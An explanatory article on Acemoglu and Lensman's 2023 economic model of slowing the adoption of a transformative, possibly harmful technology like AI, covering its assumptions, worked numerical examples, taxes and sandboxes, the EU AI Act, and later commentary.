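# Acemoglu and Lensman's model of regulating transformative technologies by slowing adoption

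## What question does the model ask, and what does it assume?

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) presents an economic model of how fast a society should adopt a new technology that speeds up growth but may prove harmful. In the model, the harm, if it comes, begins at a random date, so each year without harm makes it look less likely. Once the harm begins, some users cannot stop using the technology.

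Acemoglu is a professor of economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Lensman was a graduate student there when they released the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in July 2023. *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in September 2024. In the July 2023 abstract, they called the best path of adoption "gradual and convex" (slow at first, then faster) and stated that faster growth calls for slower adoption, without limiting this result to large damages. The body of the paper already included that limit. In their November 2023 revision, after comments from three referees, they changed the abstract's wording to "typically convex" and added the limit there too.

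Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 prompted the paper. In March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a halt to training the most powerful AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Acemoglu and Lensman mention both worries on their first page, then write that there is "little economic analysis of these issues" and that it is unclear whether slowing a promising technology "ever makes sense".

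Economists who study innovation usually worry that new technologies arrive and spread too slowly, as Joshua Gans (2024) points out in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. The closest earlier work that Acemoglu and Lensman cite, by Charles Jones and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, weighs growth against the risk of extinction. Neither model covers how fast a technology spreads from sector to sector, or what society learns about the risk in the meantime. Economists have since continued to study the question, and both *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cite Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

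### An economy with two technologies

The economy consists of a continuum of sectors, so many and so small that any fraction of them can use the new technology. This is mostly a convenience that lets adoption, written X, vary smoothly between 0 and 1. For example, X = 0.3 means that 30% of sectors use the new technology. Total output is the sum of what the sectors produce, so trouble in one sector does not reduce the inputs available to another.

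Each sector uses one of two technologies at any given time. It produces Q<sub>O</sub> with the old technology and αQ<sub>N</sub> with the new one, where Q<sub>O</sub> and Q<sub>N</sub> are the technologies' current qualities and α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. In the main results, α is the same in every sector. Both qualities grow, the old at rate g<sub>O</sub> and the new at a higher rate g<sub>N</sub>. A technology counts as transformative if it has this growth advantage and every sector can use it. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* gives the combustion engine and the transistor as comparisons, since each made people more productive at both useful and harmful things.

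Acemoglu and Lensman's published 2024 article, also titled *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, gives a numerical example in which both technologies start at quality 1. The old technology's quality grows at 2% a year, roughly the trend in rich countries. For the new one, they try 2.6% and 3.8%, based on a McKinsey forecast of what AI and other automation might add to American growth. After 20 years, the old technology reaches 1.49, and the new one reaches 1.68 at the lower rate or 2.14 at the higher.

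The new technology's quality, Q<sub>N</sub>, grows at a rate that no one in the model chooses, and it grows at that rate even if no sector uses the technology. If society delays adoption for ten years, the technology still improves during those years. The model therefore covers only adoption and cannot represent a pause in development.

### The planner

Someone has to choose which sectors adopt and when. Acemoglu and Lensman first give the choice to a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who acts for everybody and counts every harm. What the planner would do then serves as the yardstick for what firms do. The planner maximises the expected value of output minus damages, added up over all future dates, with later dates counting for less:

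V(0) = E ∫ e<sup>−ρt</sup> [Y(t) − D(t)] dt

Here Y is total output, D is total damages, and ρ is the discount rate, 4% a year in the example.

The planner is risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of losing 100 units of output counts the same as the certain loss of one unit. If the planner still slows adoption, risk aversion cannot be the reason. The same assumption makes the model poorly suited to human extinction, because it measures every harm in units of output and trades harm against output one for one. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge in a footnote that this may not hold for existential risk, and credit Jones with the point.

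Acemoglu and Lensman also require the discount rate, ρ, to be greater than the new technology's growth rate, g<sub>N</sub>. A stream of output that starts at 1 and grows forever at rate g is worth 1/(ρ − g) today. At a discount rate of 4%, the stream is worth 50 for the old technology growing at 2%, about 71 for a new technology growing at 2.6%, and 500 for one growing at 3.8%. As g<sub>N</sub> approaches ρ, the value goes to infinity and the planner can no longer compare plans. A technology that raised growth to 10% a year would therefore fit into the model only with a discount rate above 10%.

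### The disaster

In the model, a "disaster" is the point at which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. From then on, every sector that uses the technology suffers damages for as long as it keeps using it. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as disinformation that harms democracy, mass unemployment, and AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production, but they do not model any of these mechanisms. A sector's damages are δQ<sub>N</sub>, where δ differs from sector to sector and, in the example, is spread evenly from 1 to 5.

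In the model, damages grow with the technology's quality, because harm comes from misusing the same capabilities that make the technology productive. A system that writes better prose, for example, also writes better disinformation. Acemoglu and Lensman argue in their *Online Appendix* (2024) that this pattern fits many of the feared dangers of generative AI more naturally than fixed damages would. This is a judgement of plausibility that they don't support with measurements, and the result about growth depends on it.

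For most of the paper, they also assume large damages, meaning δ is at least as large as α in every sector. After a disaster, the damage from the new technology then at least equals its output, so the planner wants every sector to return to the old one.

If disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology has a probability η of having to keep it forever. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools. Once schools have built language models such as ChatGPT into their teaching, it may be impossible to remove them, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. In the numerical example, η is 0.5, and whether one sector gets stuck is independent of whether others do. As Gans notes, the model does not explain why a sector gets stuck.

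Suppose a sector has α = 1, δ = 3 and a new technology that grows at 3.8% a year. If disaster strikes in year 20, the sector is producing 2.14 just beforehand, compared with 1.49 under the old technology. The disaster causes damages of 6.41, three times the new technology's quality, which brings the sector's net contribution to −4.28. The contribution returns to 1.49 if the sector can switch back to the old technology; otherwise, the loss continues and grows by 3.8% a year. If the new technology had grown at 2.6%, the net contribution on the same day would have been −3.36.

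In the model, a disaster eventually happens with probability μ and otherwise never happens. If one is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so its chance of arriving in the next short stretch of time doesn't depend on how long society has already waited. The example sets λ at 0.05, which gives an average wait of 20 years. The date is the same for the whole economy, though Acemoglu and Lensman report that the results are identical if each sector faces a separate disaster.

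The paper later introduces firms with the same technologies and beliefs as the planner. The only difference is that each firm bears just a fraction γ of its sector's damages.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the numerical example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | adoption: share of sectors using the new technology | the planner's choice |
| g<sub>O</sub>, g<sub>N</sub> | growth rates of the old and new technologies | 2%; 2.6% or 3.8% |
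| α | output of the new technology per unit of quality | 1 |
| ρ | discount rate | 4% |
| μ | disaster belief: probability that a disaster will ever come, given none so far | 20% at the start |
| λ | arrival rate of a disaster, if one is coming | 0.05 a year |
| δ | social damages per unit of the new technology's quality | 1 to 5 |
| γ | the part of δ that the firm bears | √δ |
| η | chance that a sector cannot switch back | 0.5 |

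### No news is good news

Society does not know whether a disaster is coming. It can observe only that none has happened yet, and it updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule.

Imagine 1,000 copies of the economy, all starting with a disaster belief of 20%. In 200 of them a disaster is on its way, and in 800 it is not. After ten years, at λ = 0.05, disaster has struck in about 79 of the 200. That leaves 921 economies in which nothing has happened, and in 121 of those a disaster is still to come. An observer in a quiet economy cannot tell which sort it is, but can work out the odds: 121 out of 921, or about 13%. After 20 quiet years the belief is down to 8%, and after 40 it is 3%. In general,

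μ(t) = μ(0)e<sup>−λt</sup> / [μ(0)e<sup>−λt</sup> + 1 − μ(0)]

which is the solution of the equation in the paper, dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

A high λ means that a disaster, if there is one, comes soon, so years without one quickly lower the belief that one is coming. If a disaster would instead take a century to arrive on average (λ = 0.01), twenty years without one would lower that belief only from 20% to 17%, because a quiet start is likely whether or not a disaster is coming.

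The 20% is a rough choice. Acemoglu and Lensman took a median estimate of 10% for existential risk from a survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and doubled it to cover lesser harms. The 10% came from a question about humans failing to control advanced AI. A broader question, about AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment by any route, went to a different random group and had a median of 5%, although logically its answer should have been higher.

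Newer forecasts vary greatly with what counts as a disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly. The model's starting values imply about a 14% chance of disaster within 25 years. The model's disaster is much worse than the smaller of those events and need not be as deadly as the larger, so 14% is not absurd, but the surveys don't establish it. The starting probability also matters for a long time, since a society that began at 50% would still be at 27% after 20 years without a disaster.

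### Three features that the results rest on

**Learning goes on at the same pace whether or not anyone adopts the technology.** The believed probability of disaster depends only on its starting value, λ and the time elapsed. If every school, bank and hospital refused the new technology for 20 years, that probability would fall from 20% to 8%, just as it would if they had all adopted it on the first day. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification as "not unreasonable", since people can gradually recognise many potential misuses of a technology before its use is widespread. In the July 2023 version, they called it a natural benchmark and said it kept the mathematics tractable. Gans, who disputes the assumption, calls it "lab learning".

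**In the model, slower adoption does not make a disaster less likely.** The chance of a disaster in the coming year is roughly μλ, or 1% at the start, whether X is zero or one. Adoption only changes how many sectors are exposed. With η at 0.5, a disaster that strikes when 80% of sectors use the technology leaves 40% of all sectors stuck with it, while one that strikes at 20% leaves 10% stuck. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that wide use could itself cause a disaster, for instance by making the technology available to more people who want to misuse it. Acemoglu and Lensman list the possibility that early adoption increases risk as a subject for future work.

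**Sectors can adopt or drop the new technology at no cost until the disaster strikes.** A single random draw on the day of the disaster determines whether a sector using the technology gets stuck with it. The odds are the same for a sector that adopted the day before as for one that has used the technology for 30 years, so using it today adds only the risk of a disaster today. For a sector in the numerical example, the chance of getting stuck is about 0.5% in the first year and 0.2% a year after two decades without a disaster. A sector that tries the technology for a year and drops it before any disaster is exactly where it would have been without the trial. This assumption fits poorly with the paper's example of schools, where one would expect a language model to become harder to remove with every year that teachers plan their lessons around it.

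## Why should adoption be slow, and slower when the technology improves faster?

Because switching costs nothing before a disaster, the planner can decide each sector's case afresh at every moment, by comparing what the technology adds to output now with the risk that disaster strikes now and the sector gets stuck. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should use the new technology when

αQ<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − α)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]

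The left side is the extra output per year. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster arrives and leaves the sector unable to switch back. The bracket is the loss from getting stuck. The sector loses the old technology's output forever and suffers damages forever, less whatever the new technology still produces.

Suppose a sector with damages three times its output (δ = 3) has gone 20 years without a disaster. The disaster belief has fallen from 20% to 8.4%, so the chance of getting stuck is 0.084 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.21% a year. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, it adds 0.19 to the sector's yearly output. Getting stuck would mean a loss of 315 in present value: 75 from the lost output of the old technology and 240 from the net damages. The expected loss is 0.21% of 315, or 0.66 a year, which is more than the 0.19 gain, so the sector should wait. By year 35, the technology's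 lead has grown and the risk has shrunk enough for the sector to adopt.

Acemoglu and Lensman call this reason for delay a precautionary motive. It comes from irreversibility rather than risk aversion. If η were zero, the right side of the rule would also be zero, and every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.

Acemoglu and Lensman also write that gradual adoption is best "because this enables greater learning". This is easy to misread, since learning in their model doesn't depend on adoption. Adoption is gradual because the expected loss shrinks with each year without a disaster and sectors differ in their damages, so the gain overtakes the loss earlier in some sectors than in others.

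### The damage threshold

Solving the rule for δ gives the damage threshold, L, the level of damages below which a sector should already be using the new technology. If α and η are the same in every sector,

L = α + (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>) × [(α − e<sup>−q</sup>)/(μλη) − e<sup>−q</sup>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>)]

Here q is the quality gap, the logarithm of Q<sub>N</sub>/Q<sub>O</sub>, so e<sup>−q</sup> is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. In year 20, with growth of 2.6%, that fraction is 0.89 and the threshold L is 1.13. Damages in the example are spread evenly from 1 to 5, so about 3% of sectors have damages below the threshold, and adoption, X, should be 3%.

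Proposition 1 in the paper describes what raises or lowers the threshold L when the disaster belief and the quality gap stay constant. L is higher when the new technology suits the sectors better or is further ahead. It is lower when a disaster is more likely or would come sooner. It is also lower when the old technology grows faster, because a sector stuck with the new technology then forgoes more. Faster growth of the new technology also lowers L, as long as L is above α. With large damages, that condition holds whenever any sector has adopted.

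The formula gives these adoption paths for the two growth rates in the paper's example, assuming no disaster so far:

| Year | Disaster belief | Adoption if g<sub>N</sub> = 2.6% | Adoption if g<sub>N</sub> = 3.8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

At 2.6%, the first sectors adopt in year 18 and the last in year 43. At 3.8%, the first adopt in year 9 and the last in year 59. Adoption is further along at 3.8% until year 22, when about 7% of sectors have adopted, and then falls behind. The sector with δ = 3 adopts in year 35 at 2.6% and in year 48 at 3.8%.

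Adoption rises mostly because the believed probability of a disaster falls. If that probability stayed at 20%, adoption would never rise above 70% at the lower growth rate or 10% at the higher one, however much more productive the new technology became than the old one.

The falling belief, μ, also explains why both paths start slowly and then speed up. The damages that the planner can tolerate are roughly proportional to 1/μ, so a drop in the belief from 4% to 2% doubles them, even though the drop from 20% to 13% in the first decade is much larger. Under Proposition 3, once the new technology is more productive, the threshold accelerates if the growth advantage, g<sub>N</sub> − g<sub>O</sub>, is below a bound that rises without limit over time. The July 2023 version mistakenly required a large advantage. With the example's numbers, the bound starts at 6.4 percentage points, but the growth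 advantage can't exceed 2 points because g<sub>N</sub> must stay below the 4% discount rate. The path therefore always accelerates until every sector has adopted.

This shape depends on how the sectors differ. With damages spread evenly, every rise in L brings in a proportional number of sectors. If most sectors had damages close to 1, adoption would start fast and then slow. In their appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman also consider sectors that all have the same damages but benefit to different degrees. The sectors with the most to gain then adopt first, and the planner lowers the required benefit as the disaster belief falls. The belief falls by less each year, and so does the required benefit, so adoption starts fast and then slows. The proof covers only the limiting case in which both technologies grow at the same rate, and it holds only once the belief is below a cutoff. With 2% growth and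 the example's other numbers, the cutoff is about 31%, so a belief that starts at 20% is already below it.

### Why a faster technology can deserve slower adoption

The multiples for valuing an endless stream of output, about 71 at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%, also apply to permanent damage that grows with the technology. The extra 1.2 points of growth therefore multiply the present value of each unit of permanent damage by seven, and the damage is also larger to begin with.

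Faster growth also raises the benefits, but it raises the expected loss by more, which is why adoption should be slower. For the sector with δ = 3 in year 20, the extra output rises from 0.19 to 0.65 a year, about 3.4 times as much, while the expected loss rises from 0.66 to 4.66 a year, about seven times as much.

With 3.8% growth, about 82% of the present value of permanent damage comes more than a century after the disaster, compared with 25% with 2.6% growth. The result therefore depends on the faster growth lasting forever. If it faded after 20 or 30 years, the multiple would be nowhere near 500.

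A further reason, according to Acemoglu and Lensman, is that a delay matters little when a technology grows fast. Since the technology improves regardless of use, a sector that waits loses only the gains from the years of waiting. If no disaster ever comes, a sector that waits 20 years gives up 4.5% of the total value of switching at 2.6% growth, and just 0.7% at 3.8%. These percentages help with the intuition, but the planner's rule compares absolute amounts, and the same delay gives up about three times as much value at the higher growth rate. Waiting is still the better choice for most sectors because the expected damages rise even more.

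The early years are different because the first sectors to adopt have damages barely above their output. If one of them gets stuck with the new technology, its output and damages nearly cancel however fast both grow, so the large multiple applies to a net loss close to zero. Adoption in these sectors depends instead on how soon the new technology gains a useful lead over the old one, which happens sooner when it improves faster.

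Proposition 2 covers both effects. It has three parts:

- Adoption is lower at every date when the old technology grows faster.
- For any growth rate of the new technology, there is a date after which a slightly higher rate would mean less adoption. This date comes earlier for faster technologies.
- As g<sub>N</sub> approaches the discount rate, adoption at any given date falls to zero.

The date in the second part can be very late. Acemoglu and Lensman write that the benefit of a quicker lead can dominate "only at short time horizons". In their own example, though, the appendix's formula puts the date about 250 years out for a technology that grows at 2.6%, two centuries after the last sector has adopted. For a technology that grows at 3.8%, the date is about year 10. Speeding up the slower technology a little would thus make the planner adopt it more quickly all the way through. A wider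 range of growth rates, with everything else in the example unchanged, shows where the effect turns:

| Growth rate of the new technology | Value of a permanent damage, as a multiple of its first year | Adoption starts | Adoption is complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6% | 71 | year 18 | year 43 |
| 3.0% | 100 | year 13 | year 41 |
| 3.4% | 167 | year 11 | year 44 |
| 3.8% | 500 | year 9 | year 59 |
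| 3.9% | 1,000 | year 9 | year 70 |

Full adoption comes earliest at a growth rate of about 3%. Up to that rate, a faster-growing technology should be adopted faster, as one would expect. Above it, faster growth delays full adoption, which takes 113 years at 3.99%. The paradox therefore holds only at growth rates close to the discount rate. Even the narrower published abstract omits this limit, stating that when damages are large and proportional to productivity, a higher growth rate "leads to slower optimal adoption".

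According to Proposition 3, faster growth also slows the rise of the threshold, for a given belief and quality gap, once the new technology is far enough ahead. No lead is necessary at 3.8% growth, but at 2.6% the new technology must first be about 18% better than the old one, which takes 28 years.

### Small damages and fixed damages

Faster growth has the opposite effect in sectors whose damages are smaller than their output (δ < α), because their output net of damages also grows faster. After a disaster, the planner would return such a sector to the old technology only until the new technology's output minus damages exceeded the old one's output. With δ = 0.5, this happens when the new technology is twice as good as the old one. In the example, that is year 39 at 3.8% growth and year 116 at 2.6%. A sector that gets stuck with the new technology in year 20 is therefore worse off for 19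 years at the faster growth rate and for 96 years at the slower one.

In Proposition 4, adoption among low-damage sectors rises with the new technology's growth rate, g<sub>N</sub>. Some delay can still be worthwhile, because being unable to switch back to the old technology is costly for a time. If the new technology starts far enough behind, some of these sectors should delay adoption even as g<sub>N</sub> approaches the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the mixed case with damages that range from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 5. The low-damage sectors adopt first, and they adopt sooner when growth is faster. The high-damage sectors follow the same adoption paths as before.

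A regulator would rarely know in advance which kind of sector it was dealing with. Acemoglu and Lensman note that when damages are uncertain, any chance of large damages lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damages are small. They state this in one sentence, without a formal result.

The other condition is that damages grow with the technology's quality. In another extension, the appendix fixes each sector's damages at a constant amount, again between 1 and 5. If a sector's damages are always 3, the new technology becomes the better choice, even after a disaster, in about year 45 at 3.8% growth and year 80 at 2.6%. Faster growth now means more adoption at every date, and adoption is much quicker than in the main example at both growth rates. For a planner who expects AI to become more productive without becoming more harmful, the model therefore implies that faster improvement calls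 for faster adoption. Harms probably differ in whether they grow with capability. The cost of cleaning up after a failed rollout, for instance, need not rise with the system's quality.

### The 2023 inputs and newer forecasts

The dates in the example depend a lot on the starting belief about the probability of disaster. If that belief is 5% instead of 20%, full adoption comes in year 24 at 2.6% growth and year 35 at 3.8%. If it is 50%, full adoption comes in years 64 and 83. People hold views across that whole range. In a 2023 survey cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The audience at the event, a discussion of the subject at Harvard University, gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, but these people had chosen to attend. Both sets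 of estimates are for a narrower event than the model's disaster, so they suggest a range for the starting belief but can't determine its value.

The McKinsey forecast behind the example ranged from 0.6 to 3.6 extra percentage points of growth a year. Acemoglu and Lensman called their higher choice, 1.8 points, conservative. But they could not have raised it much, because the midpoint of McKinsey's range, 2.1 points, would put g<sub>N</sub> at 4.1%, just above the discount rate.

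In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public about American growth. The median economist expected 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5% in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average. These forecasts are only loosely comparable with g<sub>N</sub>, because the model's economy grows at that rate only once every sector has adopted the technology, but they lie on either side of the turning point at 3%. With the example's other numbers, a technology growing at 2.5% should start spreading in year 20 and reach every sector in year 45, while one growing at 3.5% should start in year 10 and finish in year 46. On economists' median forecasts, adoption should therefore start earlier if AI progresses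 rapidly, but finish at almost the same time.

The other groups expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, with median forecasts for the late 2040s of 4.0% among the skilled forecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts. At a 4% discount rate, the model is undefined for all of these growth rates, because it requires g<sub>N</sub> to be below ρ. The finding that adoption falls to zero applies to growth rates just below the discount rate, not to the higher rates that many AI experts expect if progress is rapid.

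## What rules does the model recommend, and how has it been used to argue for caution about AI?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner who counts every harm would adopt slowly, but firms make the actual choices and would adopt faster. Each sector has one firm, which keeps all of the sector's output as profit but bears only the private damages, γ, rather than the harm to everyone, δ. The firm follows the planner's rule with γ in place of δ, so it adopts once the damage threshold, L, rises above γ.

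In the numerical example, γ is the square root of δ, so a firm whose sector has δ = 4 bears half of the harm. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, this firm adopts in year 29, while the planner would wait until year 40. At 3.8%, the dates are year 37 and year 54. The whole economy shows the same gap, assuming no disaster so far:

| Year | Firms, g<sub>N</sub> = 2.6% | Planner, g<sub>N</sub> = 2.6% | Firms, g<sub>N</sub> = 3.8% | Planner, g<sub>N</sub> = 3.8% |
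| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 7% | 3% | 12% | 5% |
| 30 | 92% | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% | 97% | 30% |

Firms and the planner start in the same year, because a sector with δ = 1 also has γ = 1, so its firm bears all of the harm. After that, firms adopt faster than the planner. Private damages range only from 1 to 2.24 across the economy, while social damages range from 1 to 5, so L has to rise much less before every firm has adopted. Proposition 5 shows that the earlier results about growth also hold for firms. Unregulated firms finish adopting in about year 31 at 2.6% growth and about year 40 at 3.8%.

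Even these firms are cautious, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that γ is at least as large as α, so a firm's own losses after a disaster would be at least as large as its output from the new technology. A firm that bore none of the harm would adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive than the old one, which happens at the start of the example. The example may therefore understate how early an unregulated market would adopt.

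Firms can also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. The platforms would then be among the first to adopt, although the planner would want them among the last. This example does not fit the assumption about γ well, since a platform that profits from disinformation has no reason to stop after the disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge in a footnote that, without the assumption, some firms would keep using the technology even when they could switch back. Their proposed rules would not solve that problem because the rules apply only before a disaster.

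### A tax for each sector

The most precise remedy is a use tax, a charge on a firm for using the new technology before any disaster. The right tax for a sector equals the expected harm that its firm ignores:

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)

In the sector with δ = 4 and γ = 2, the chance of getting stuck is 0.5% a year on the first day. At 2.6% growth, the ignored harm has a present value of 2/0.014, or about 143. The tax is therefore 0.71, or 71% of the 1 the sector would produce with the new technology. At 3.8% growth, the ignored harm has a present value of 1,000 and the tax is 500% of output.

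No firm in this sector would adopt on the first day, because the new technology is not yet better than the old one. The tax matters only between the date when the firm would adopt without it and the date when the planner would adopt. At 2.6% growth, the tax is about 20% of output in year 29, more than the 16% the firm would gain by switching. By year 40 it has fallen to 12%, and the firm adopts on the planner's date. At 3.8% growth, the tax falls from about 95% of output in year 37 to 41% in year 54.

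While no disaster happens, the tax always falls as a share of output, because the believed probability of a disaster falls. The amount in money, which Proposition 7 covers, shrinks to zero only if λ is greater than g<sub>N</sub>, as it is in the example, where λ is 5%. If λ were 1%, meaning a disaster took a century to arrive on average, the amount would eventually grow without limit, though more slowly than output.

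To set the tax, a regulator needs to know δ and γ for every sector, the chance of getting stuck, the disaster belief and the technology's long-run growth rate. The tax is so sensitive to the growth rate that expecting 3.9% growth instead of 3.8% would double the first-day tax to 1,000% of output. Any tax larger than the firm's gain works as a ban, so the exact figure matters less than the date when the tax falls low enough for the firm to adopt.

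Acemoglu and Lensman leave out taxes on damage after a disaster. By then, every firm that can switch back to the old technology has done so, and a tax would not change what the others do. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore doubt that firms would believe a government that threatened such a tax.

### One tax for everyone, or a sandbox

A regulator that can't tell sectors apart could charge every firm the same tax. This delays adoption but adds the same cost for every firm, so the firms with the lowest private damages still adopt first. A single tax can reproduce the planner's choices only if private damages rise with social damages (Proposition 8). They do in the numerical example, so a single tax works there. The regulator sets it at the right level for the sector the planner would admit next.

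A single tax works poorly when sectors would adopt in a different order from the one the planner prefers. Suppose that half of all sectors are like hospitals, with δ = 2 and γ = 2, and half are like social media platforms, with δ = 4 and γ = 1. At 2.6% growth, the planner would let hospitals adopt in year 29 and platforms in year 40. Without regulation, platforms adopt in year 18 and hospitals in year 29. Any single tax that keeps the platforms out also keeps the hospitals out. By the reasoning in Acemoglu and Lensman's appendix, the best single tax keeps everyone out until the threshold L reaches the average damages, which are 3 here, and then lets everyone in. That happens in year 35, six years later than the planner would choose for hospitals and five years earlier than it would choose for platforms.

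A regulatory sandbox can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. In this model, a sandbox lets sectors with damages below some limit adopt whenever they like and bars the others until a set date. With a limit of 3 and a date of year 40, hospitals adopt in year 29 and platforms in year 40, as the planner would choose. A sandbox matches the planner's choices less closely when sectors have many different levels of damage, because the ban ends for all barred sectors at once and firms below the limit can still adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that combining a sandbox with a single tax is better than either alone.

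Proposition 9 shows that some sandbox is better than no regulation, provided every firm bears less than the full harm. The proof is based on the first barred firm that would otherwise have adopted. On the day it would adopt, its gain equals its expected loss. Because the firm bears only part of the harm, society would lose from the adoption, so holding the firm back slightly longer must help. This argument supports a short delay. Keeping the bar in place for too long could be worse than no regulation, because society would lose decades of extra output.

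A sandbox requires less detailed information than sector-by-sector taxes. The regulator must know which sectors are more dangerous and roughly when the danger has fallen far enough, but doesn't need a figure for every sector.

### The EU's AI Act and testing before release

Acemoglu and Lensman think it reasonable to assume that regulators know something about harms by sector, and point to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. The proposal applied different rules to an AI system depending on whether its intended use counted as high-risk, as in critical infrastructure, managing workers or law enforcement. They write that their results "provide a foundation for this regulatory approach" and suggest that governments should update such rules as AI becomes more capable and society learns more about the risks.

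The EU has since adopted the AI Act, in 2024. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a risk-based law that bans some uses outright and provides for testing in regulatory sandboxes before full deployment. Companies use these sandboxes to learn about a system's harms. The sandbox in Acemoglu and Lensman's model involves no testing, and a test would have no value there, because society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. The model therefore supports the Act's sorting of uses by risk but has no bearing on the testing.

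Guerreiro and colleagues do study testing, in a model with two periods and one developer. The developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or first try it on a limited group of users. Testing on a larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it exposes more people to the harm. In the second period, the developer can expand the release or withdraw the system. The developer bears little of the harm and expects less of it than the rest of society does.

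That optimism undermines taxes. If the government and the developer hold the same beliefs, charging the developer for whatever harm occurs gives the best outcome. But a developer who expects no harm expects to pay nothing, so it releases the system. The government could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects, but it would have to adjust the tax for the developer's beliefs, which it can't observe. Developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to lower their tax.

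The same problem affects the use tax, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that firms and the planner hold the same beliefs about disaster. If the firm with δ = 4 were certain that no disaster would ever come, then at 2.6% growth the tax described above would hold it back only until about year 32 instead of year 40, because the regulator sets the tax assuming that the firm also fears its own share of the damage.

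Guerreiro and colleagues propose direct limits instead. When the harm is uncertain enough, the regulator caps the number of users in the first period, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal based on the results. In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome whatever the developer believes. The regulator has to set the cap because an optimistic developer would always choose a larger test. If a release can't be undone, testing serves no purpose, so the regulator either permits or forbids the system.

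The result against taxes applies to a constant charge per user. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax taking all revenue from any developer who chose the wrong number of users would work as well as the cap, though such a tax is effectively a cap. They also measure welfare by society's beliefs and assume that developers are more optimistic. If a regulator were too pessimistic, the same rule would block useful systems. They accept that charging for actual harm works better when developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree little, and suggest American reliance on liability fits this case.

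### The model in the press and in policy

In a 2023 Quartz article, Tim Fernholz presented the working paper as an economic case for slowing AI. He correctly reported that it tentatively recommends slower deployment and that a tax combined with limits on certain sectors might work best. He also called tax schemes ineffective in theory, which goes further than the published results. In the model, taxes set sector by sector work perfectly, and a single tax usually helps.

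Acemoglu gave his own interpretation in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024). He disputed the idea that technology should always advance at maximum speed, saying, "I don't think there's any rule like that in economics." He said that government regulation could slow adoption, as could an end to the hype that drives investment. The article describes the paper as advice to adopt a technology at a measured pace while people mitigate its problems. But the model doesn't include mitigation, since δ stays the same however long society waits.

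Acemoglu's own forecast for AI is also far below the growth rates in the model. He told MIT that AI would raise American GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, or roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. In the model's numerical example, the new technology has a growth advantage of 0.6 or 1.8 points a year. The comparison is loose, since the model's advantage lasts forever and his forecast covers a decade. But with an advantage of 0.1 points and everything else unchanged, the first sectors should adopt in year 40 and the last in year 65. The delay would be long because the technology offers so little, whereas the paper warns about fast growth.

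Acemoglu's forecast had barely changed by June 2026, when Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed him for *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. He called for global governance of AI and wanted to keep the "AI race" from getting out of control. In August, in Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026), he praised recent advances in coding and mathematics and said, "We need to redirect AI." By this he means building tools that make workers more effective instead of replacing them. Neither interview mentions the model. The model also leaves out choices about how people use a technology. In their conclusion, Acemoglu and Lensman write that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse, so the case for delay would be weaker if governments redirected AI.

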